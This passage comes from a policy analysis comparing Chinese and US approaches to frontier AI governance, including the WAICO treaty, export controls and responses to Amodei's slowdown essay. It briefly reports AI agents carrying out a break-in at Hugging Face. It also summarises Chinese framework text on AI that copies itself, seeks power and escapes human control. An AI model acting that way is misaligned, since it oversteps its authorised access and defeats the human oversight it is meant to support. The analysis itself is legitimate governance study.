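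The plan contains nothing specifically about frontier risk. Its preamble mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges" without listing them. The plan doesn't mention biological weapons, models that deceive their users, or models that copy themselves, all of which ministers from other countries had described as dangers in Seoul. It uses the word "frontier" once, to call AI "a new frontier in human development".

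The safety passages are harder to interpret in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The phrase usually translated as "AI safety" can therefore cover loss of control over a model, data theft or a chatbot's criticism of the Party. Point 10 covers data protection in more detail than any other safety issue, so "AI safety risks" doesn't necessarily mean loss of control.

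The phrase "human control" doesn't appear in the plan, which instead uses the vaguer "controllability" twice, in lists with reliability and fairness. Over three documents, China's wording went from AI that "always remains under human control" to "human decision-making and supervision" and then to a general quality that AI should have. It seems unlikely that Beijing was losing interest in the problem, since a Chinese government framework published two months later discusses loss of control at some length. Beijing may have wanted a text about growth that developing countries would like.

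The plan does not limit AI capability, compute or training. Point 10 mentions training only in connection with the security of the data that developers collect for it. Most of the plan would lead a country that followed it to build more data centres and train more models.

#### The UN as "main channel"

In point 11, China asks countries to "take the U.N. as the main channel" and to support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. China published the plan a month before the General Assembly settled the terms for both. The two UN bodies can only study and discuss AI, whereas in 2023 China had supported talks on an institution to govern it.

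The plan's aims for the UN channel are to help developing countries, reduce the digital divide and respect national sovereignty and "developmental differences". A government could pursue all of these aims and still oppose international inspections of its data centres. The plan therefore doesn't show that China supports strong international rules, though commentators sometimes infer that support from its preference for the UN.

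### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in his opening speech at the 2025 conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Action Plan, published the same day, doesn't name the organisation.

China took a year to turn the proposal into a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. WAICO is to be based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi told the conference on 17 July that WAICO answered the call of the Global South.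 According to the same report, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed later, on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania. By 12 August Wang was referring to 38 founding states, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Kommersant, 2026), an article by Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on the BRICS group of emerging economies.

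Sytnik points out that no founder belongs to the G7 or the European Union. The United States is therefore absent, along with Britain, Japan, France and Germany. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. India also wants to speak for the Global South and had hosted its own AI summit five months earlier.

#### What the organisation can do

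Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, reviewed the agreement article by article. The agreement's four purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address AI's risks together. WAICO would match countries that need AI with suppliers, help them build skills, encourage open-source work, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It would deal only with civilian AI.

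Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce legally binding rules. That is possible, but the functions he lists are about coordination and consensus, and the members couldn't do much about frontier AI by themselves because hardly any of them apart from China has a company near the frontier. A WAICO rule that capped training would restrict Chinese developers but not American ones, so Beijing would have little reason to propose it.

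A council makes the decisions, and each member has one vote. It tries for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founders joined, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could pass a decision if nobody abstained. China has no veto, so the other members could outvote it.

China's influence will probably come from hosting the secretariat, keeping the official record of who has joined, and having the largest AI industry of any member. The organisation can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. Sytnik notes that the agreement doesn't limit the share a single donor can give or require a public register of gifts. It also provides no permanent, independent scientific advice, which could matter if members are to agree on technical standards that Chinese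 experts know best.

#### Has it started?

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China ratified it on 6 November, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the state broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November.

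One more is needed, and it is unclear whether it has arrived. The Russian accounting site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's own resolution, so it may have confused the two. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing, where Iran suggested a department for AI ethics. Signatories can hold a preparatory meeting before a treaty takes effect, so the summit doesn't prove that the agreement is in force.

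The low number is mainly meant to let the organisation start quickly, but Magliveras sees a risk in it. With three members, two would make a quorum, and he warns that one vote in favour could then carry a decision. Under the usual meaning of "present and voting", that would happen only if the other member abstained. He is still right to worry, more broadly, that an organisation with a worldwide mandate could spend its first months as an arrangement between China and one or two partners.

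The six questions give these answers for the Action Plan and the WAICO agreement.

| Question | Action Plan, 2025 | WAICO agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | nobody; China addresses it to "all parties" | states that ratify or accept it |
| Does it limit development or use? | neither | neither |
| Threshold | none; suggests risk tiers without defining them | none |
| Checks on compliance | none | no inspection of AI among its functions |
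| Legal force | a policy proposal | a binding treaty, once in force |
| Leaving | nothing to leave | at least one year's notice |

Unlike most AI texts China has accepted, the WAICO agreement creates legal duties, mostly those of membership, such as paying an annual contribution. China ratified it in less than four months, which is decent evidence that Beijing can bind itself quickly when the leadership wants to. It is poor evidence that Beijing would do the same for a cap on frontier AI, because a cap would restrict China far more than membership does.

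### Is it a bid for influence?

Many foreign observers read the Action Plan and WAICO as an attempt to win over developing countries. ANSI saw in the plan an "ambition to shape global AI governance" at a time of growing technological competition. Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters are focused on Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America, and less concerned with the West. SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for Europe, describes WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

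Plenty of evidence supports this view. Nine of the thirteen points offer growth or access. Sytnik writes that, along with WAICO, Beijing promised developing countries 5,000 training places and promised 30 countries a weather-warning system. Beijing also issued another plan for international cooperation at the 2026 conference. Its eight areas include more high-quality data, better access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

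Sytnik sees WAICO as a continuation of China's long effort to spread its technical standards through international committees, contracts and aid programmes. If a ministry in Laos trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts Chinese tests for those models, switching to an American supplier later becomes expensive.

But not all the members are choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that it may exclude countries that join both. China's influence within BRICS is also limited. The group's leaders welcomed the Shanghai conference in their September declaration but didn't mention WAICO.

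China's bid for influence among developing countries makes it harder in one respect for Beijing to agree to a cap. For three years it has told these countries that everyone has an equal right to develop AI and that exclusive groups shouldn't hold them back. If it then agreed with Washington on a global ceiling, some of those countries would suspect the two leaders of protecting their lead. A cap that applied only near the frontier may avoid this problem. In October 2026 Guo Jiakun spoke of each country's right to the basic capacity for independent AI development, which such a cap would leave intact, according to a China Media Group report that the Serbian newspaper Kurir published as *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*. But he was talking about development aid, not offering to accept a cap.

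### What China says and requires at home

Others think China's concern about safety is real. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, argued in Time in August 2025 that China was taking safety seriously and the United States should too. The Action Plan alone gives this view little support, since its safety point is short and general. Better evidence comes from what Chinese leaders tell their own officials and what regulators ask of Chinese companies, because neither is meant mainly for a foreign audience.

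In April 2025, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, a pairing that also appears in the Action Plan's preamble. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. He also pressed for self-reliance in chips and software and gave no sign of wanting Chinese developers to slow down.

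At Davos that January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence until the brakes work. Supporters of a cap like the comparison, but it is at least as much an argument for better safety measures as for a cap.

#### Loss of control in the Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most explicit Chinese text on extreme risk. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024, and version 2.0 followed in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

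Both versions describe a future AI that might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. They describe loss of control more bluntly than the Bletchley Declaration does. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that operators be able to shut systems down in extreme situations. The misuses it covers include help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

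Version 2.0 grades risk in five levels, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. The last criterion matters for a cap because it means Chinese experts have at least considered treating capability itself as a source of danger. But the framework is guidance. It attaches no penalty to the top level and sets no point at which a developer must stop training.

One Chinese text comes close to setting a stopping point for frontier AI. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework for frontier models with "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. If a model crosses one, its developer should suspend deployment or development. The framework is voluntary, like the companies' promise in Seoul, and doesn't commit the government, but it shows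 that people close to the government can discuss a halt openly.

#### The binding rules

China's legally binding rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. An accompanying technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought not to answer. Much of the testing is for political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model that is good at hacking could still pass.

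Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video. Some labels are visible to the user, and others are stored in the file's metadata for software to read. The labels help people recognise fakes, but the rule does not limit how powerful a model may be.

A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation. In the article on AI, the state promises to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, but the article sets no limit on training data or computing infrastructure.

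None of these rules caps frontier development, and the 2023 measures expressly exclude AI that a company develops without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a laboratory trained the most capable model in the world and let only its own researchers use it, the measures wouldn't require it to register the model or have it assessed. With superintelligence, the danger might well arise at that stage, before the model is released.

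China controls its AI companies more tightly than the United States does in some ways. For example, an unregistered chatbot can't lawfully be sold to the Chinese public. Chinese regulators have experience testing models and removing services, which would be useful if the leadership ever wanted to enforce a cap. So far they have used those powers to decide what the public may see and use. American export controls, which Beijing has opposed since the Initiative, are probably the main external limit on how much compute Chinese developers can buy.

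## The US AI Action Plan and the rejection of global governance

Neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump proposed a cap on frontier AI. Biden's administration required American companies to report what they were building and wanted to test it. Trump ended the compulsory reporting in January 2025 and rejected international governance of AI. He inherited one hard limit, on the sale of advanced chips to China, which he has loosened in some ways and extended in others.

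### Biden's reporting threshold

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

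At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with a trillion parameters passes 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Few if any models had used that much compute when Biden signed the order, so he was mostly preparing for the next generation of models.

The order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, but it did not cap the size of those runs. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have had to notify the Commerce Department and describe its security, and could then have gone ahead. The order gave officials no power to refuse, even if the tests had alarming results. A cap at 10²⁶ would have made the run illegal. The order also applied only under American law, so a Chinese company training a model in China had nothing to report.

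Still, a government can't enforce a cap without knowing who is training which models. Reporting would have been a useful first step towards a cap, whether or not Biden intended it as one.

Biden's officials also worked with other governments on testing. They set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and in November 2024 they hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. China was not a member. The institutes compared methods and tried joint tests. This work would help anyone who later had to verify a treaty, but the network had no authority to block the release of an AI model.

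Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. In June his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" but keeping much of the testing work.

### The Action Plan's international chapter

The administration set out its own policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with the claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the administration repealed Biden's order because the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The United States could meet that goal under a cap, but a government in a race has little reason to want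 one.

The international chapter begins with exports. The administration wanted to sell complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and expected those countries to buy from rivals if it didn't. Companies would propose packages to the Commerce Department, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals.

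The chapter also criticises international bodies and China's influence in them. It says too many efforts by the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the OECD and others had produced burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends that American diplomats argue in these bodies for rules that favour innovation, a milder position than the rejection of global governance that followed two months later.

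The administration was much keener on international coordination when the limits would fall on China. It wanted allies to adopt American export controls and threatened tariffs against countries that undercut the controls. It preferred to work through groups of willing countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". Because the administration wanted limits that the United States and its partners would impose on others, the plan is poor evidence that it opposes all international limits on AI.

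The plan called for the Commerce Department to explore location verification, which uses features in a chip to show which country it is in, as a way to find smuggled chips. This could also help inspectors enforce a compute cap, because they would need to know where the large collections of chips were.

The plan also warns that the most powerful AI systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It asks CAISI to test for these dangers together with developers, and to examine Chinese models for hidden backdoors. According to the plan, American models are ahead, so their dangers are "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The testing is therefore meant to prepare the country's defences, and the plan sets no test result that would require a developer to stop.

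The US AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It proposes research into how models work and how to control them, partly so that the armed forces can rely on AI. This is fairly close to the concern about control that governments expressed at Bletchley, but the plan treats control as an engineering problem to solve while development continues.

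To guard against biological weapons, the administration proposed checks on sales of synthetic DNA. Laboratories with federal funding could buy it only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer. Even if an AI system explained how to make a virus, the user would struggle to get the material. The administration wanted allies to adopt the same checks.

### What the United States told the UN in September 2025

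Michael Kratsios spoke at the Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes him as rejecting any sort of international oversight. CSIS reported that he instead offered American technology and wanted to help other countries build their own AI systems on it.

CSIS also noted that he called existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future, an "ideological fixation". This remark is better evidence of whether the US would accept a cap than his general objection to global governance, because a government is unlikely to give up much to prevent a danger it considers imaginary.

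Axios pointed out that this position could leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to respond to an AI disaster. The incident channel with China, announced a year later, partly addresses that concern. Trump still rejected wider rules in November 2026, when he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

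China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said in the same Security Council debate that AI must remain under human control, and he wanted to prevent weapons that kill without human intervention. But he also attacked "erecting high fences around a small yard", according to the United Nations transcript. The phrase comes from Biden's officials, who used it to describe strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, including AI chips.

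#### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

A day earlier, Trump had made a proposal to the General Assembly that seemed inconsistent with this. He promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as quoted in Foreign Policy Blogs' *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations saw this as the only point in the speech where he asked other countries to work together.

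The convention, which dates from 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created an inspection system. Trump's speech therefore appeared to reverse more than two decades of opposition, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), published on the disarmament website The Trench. But Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and the article found little substance in what he said.

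He didn't explain what the AI system would examine. It could perhaps search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But equipment for growing vaccines can also grow anthrax, so a suspicious pattern would rarely prove anything, and someone would still need permission to inspect the laboratory.

It is unclear whether officials built any part of the system or presented a design to the convention's members. Even a finished system would have used AI to check compliance with the convention, rather than limiting AI itself. The proposal shows that Trump is willing to endorse the idea of verifying an arms treaty, but it is weak evidence that he would accept inspections of American data centres.

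### Chip export controls

The United States enforces one hard limit related to frontier AI. American law requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, including many chips made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models.

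The controls have changed direction several times.

| Date | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | Biden | more chips, plus sales in other countries to companies with headquarters in China |
| December 2024 | Biden | high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more equipment |
| January 2025 | Biden | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide and controls on some models' parameters |
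| April 2025 | Trump | a halt to sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China |
| May 2025 | Trump | no enforcement of the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Trump | H20 sales allowed again |
| December 2025 | Trump | sales of the more powerful H200 allowed to approved customers |
| November 2026 | Trump | licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

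US export controls on chips restrict access to compute, as a compute cap would, but China never agreed to them and they don't limit the size of anyone's model. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford. A Chinese company can train a model of any size on chips made in China, or on a large enough number of the weaker American ones. The United States has both tightened and loosened the controls, and it can do so without consulting China.

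Trump's remarks suggest that he wants to keep a gap between the two countries. He told Fox News in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, CNA reported. China would then be allowed better chips as the frontier advanced, whereas a cap would stop both countries at the same point.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the H200 remains, for now, the best American AI chip that China can buy with a licence (Reuters, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that China had ordered few of them while it built up its own chip industry. He also argued that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which implies that a cap would weaken that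 defence.

#### The rental gap

The October 2023 rule covered chips sold abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether it also covered renting out the use of a chip. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

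US officials had tried to close other gaps earlier in 2026. In June, China's Commerce Ministry responded to one attempt by accusing Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

On 16 November, Washington addressed the rental of computing power with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in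 Singapore.

The rule also applies if a data centre's customers change after it buys the chips. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and then rents many of them to a company in Shenzhen, it would need the licence itself. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain one. Officials will decide each application on its merits, so the rule isn't a complete ban. It exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

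The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, it works out as:

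12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

If the chips achieved 40 percent of that peak, they would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The threshold is therefore much too low to single out frontier training. The bureau may have set it this low partly because it also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models, which takes far less computing power than training them. The low figure also makes it harder to split a large job between sites, and the rule counts data centres that work together over a network as one.

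The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited renting to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about earlier deals "contestable", and the National Law Review mocked the idea that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing.

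The November rule also formally ended Biden's Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed a licence requirement for exporting the parameters of some of the most powerful models. The requirement covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Trump's officials had never enforced it, but it was the export control that dealt most directly with frontier models.

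#### Beijing's objection and Washington's answer

The rule came out two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the United States was applying its own law to business between other countries. He said it also went against what the two governments had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

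Washington responds that the rule only stops companies from getting around existing limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as bringing the rules on renting chips into line with those on shipping them. In the rule, officials warned that advanced models could help China's military and intelligence services with weapons of mass destruction, spying and disinformation.

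The two governments were arguing about trade and military rivalry, and neither cited the risk of AI escaping human control, which a cap on superintelligence would address, in defense of its position. But the dispute may affect the chances of a cap. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits on development. Beijing might equally see a cap as another way to hold back Chinese companies, particularly if Washington proposed it while the controls remained in place.

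### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

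The accord is purely domestic. No foreign government or Chinese company signed it, so it doesn't assure American developers that competitors in China will be equally careful. Auditors with real access could one day provide the kind of evidence a treaty partner would ask for, but auditing checks how a company manages its work, while a cap would also restrict what it may build.

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

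Some members of Congress want far more than auditors. Roll Call reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. An American ban would limit development, but by itself it would bind only people and companies under American jurisdiction. Stopping Chinese developers would take a treaty or a matching Chinese law.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but such a ban would still be hard to pass. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, which is far from certain, they would need four Republicans. Trump would probably veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of those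 voting in each chamber, the same share that a treaty needs in the Senate.

Congress also can't negotiate with China. It could pass a resolution urging Trump to seek an agreement, but he could ignore it. A law could delay an American limit until China adopted an equivalent one. This would answer the objection that the United States was stopping alone, but the law would face the same veto. The Democrats' new power is most useful for hearings, because the majority party runs the committees and can summon company heads and officials without Republican votes.

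Bills that restrict China have better prospects. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the same rental of computing power as the November rule. VOA reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed that rule. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that such measures would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

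China has retaliated before. After Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Both governments suspended those measures in a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets.

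## How both governments answered calls to slow AI in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said publicly that frontier development should slow. Reporters asked both governments about the idea within days, and it came up at the UN Security Council later that month. The replies are the closest either government has come to answering a proposal to limit frontier development itself. Trump rejected a slowdown outright. China attacked the best-known plan for a slowdown but didn't say whether it wanted development to slow.

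### Earlier appeals

Both governments had heard similar appeals before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't pause quickly. The Biden administration didn't take up the idea. Asked about calls for a pause, Biden's press secretary pointed to federal AI policy work already under way, and a few days later Biden said companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

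In July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button on AI at critical moments. He was discussing how to test and control AI systems, so his remark supports being able to switch off a dangerous system rather than pausing the whole industry's research.

The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Neither government adopted the ban. On 1 November Xi Jinping promoted his planned AI cooperation organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. These steps reflect each government's priorities, but neither was a reply to the statement, so they don't show what officials thought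 of the argument for a ban.

### Amodei's plan and the American lead

AI company employees called for slower development in a letter in July 2026. Officials instead replied to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, reported that he was worried by AI's growing ability to improve itself and by the recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's AI agents had carried out the break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* reported Amodei's prediction that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down.

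His plan had three steps, starting with outside evaluators who would have the same continuous access to a company as its employees. Anthropic promised to take this step on its own. Coordination between companies, and then between countries, would follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match the promise on evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support. *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, in South Korea's OhmyNews, noted that Altman and Musk had publicly endorsed slowing down, but not the essay's proposals on China.

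Those proposals were central to the plan. Amodei thought the United States could slow down only by as much as it was ahead of China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake it. He therefore wanted Washington to do several things to protect the lead:

- keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from being sold to China;
- stop chip smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad;
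- act against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one;
- prevent the theft of model parameters.

He expected the American lead to grow considerably over three to five years if the government did this well, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*.

A hypothetical example shows why he combined these measures with a slowdown. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese developers keep their normal pace. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the lead lasts eighteen months. If export controls also held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal speed, the gap would close by a quarter of a month every month, and the slowdown could last three years. After that, the Americans would have to speed up again unless China had agreed to slow down too.

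Amodei accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he was proposing to ask for it while trying to keep China behind.

Amodei's plan also differed from a cap, because a slowdown only delays when developers reach a given level of capability. He wanted to use the extra time to make AI safer, and expected progress to look fast even with the slowdown. A government could reasonably accept his plan but refuse a permanent cap. It could also accept a cap set far above current models and see no need to slow down yet.

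### What Beijing said

Several Chinese statements appeared around the same time. They differ in authority, and one came out before the essay, though some news reports treated them as a single response. The table starts with the most authoritative.

| Source | Date | What it was answering | On slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, written reply | 15 September | a follow-up question from Bloomberg | no direct answer |
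| Foreign Ministry, press briefing | 14 September | a question about the slowdown and China | no direct answer |
| Commerce Ministry | 9 September | an American warning about distillation | issued before the essay |
| Global Times | 13–15 September | the essay | attacked its measures against China |

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave his first reply at a regular briefing on Monday 14 September. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" and that this served no one's interest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) adds that he wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development of AI.

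In Chinese, Guo spoke of people spreading "threat narratives", which could mean stories about AI as a threat, about China as a threat, or both. The English translation, "fearmongering", makes it sound as if he was dismissing the dangers of AI. According to OhmyNews, a Reuters reporter had asked him about both the proposed slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. His reply fits the claim about China better, because "confrontation" and "vicious competition" describe how countries treat each other.

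On 15 September, Bloomberg asked the ministry to expand on its view of the slowdown and say how it assessed risks such as AI-made biological weapons, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). Guo's written reply was longer and much more concerned with safety. He said AI was developing at "incredible speed", which made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and "prevent it from getting out of control", as translated in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He called for a global framework based on broad consensus, with the UN in the main role, and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

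Guo also mentioned that Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework the day before, with an updated classification of risks. It is therefore very unlikely that he meant the risks were imaginary when he complained about threat narratives.

Neither reply directly addressed the pace of development. Guo described the speed of AI as a reason for better safeguards but did not say whether it was also a reason to slow down. He probably left this out deliberately, since Bloomberg had asked him specifically about the slowdown and he had a day to prepare the second answer.

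#### The Commerce Ministry's statement

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". This seems to be a mistake, because the ministry used almost the same words on 9 September in a statement carried by Xinhua, three days before Amodei published the essay.

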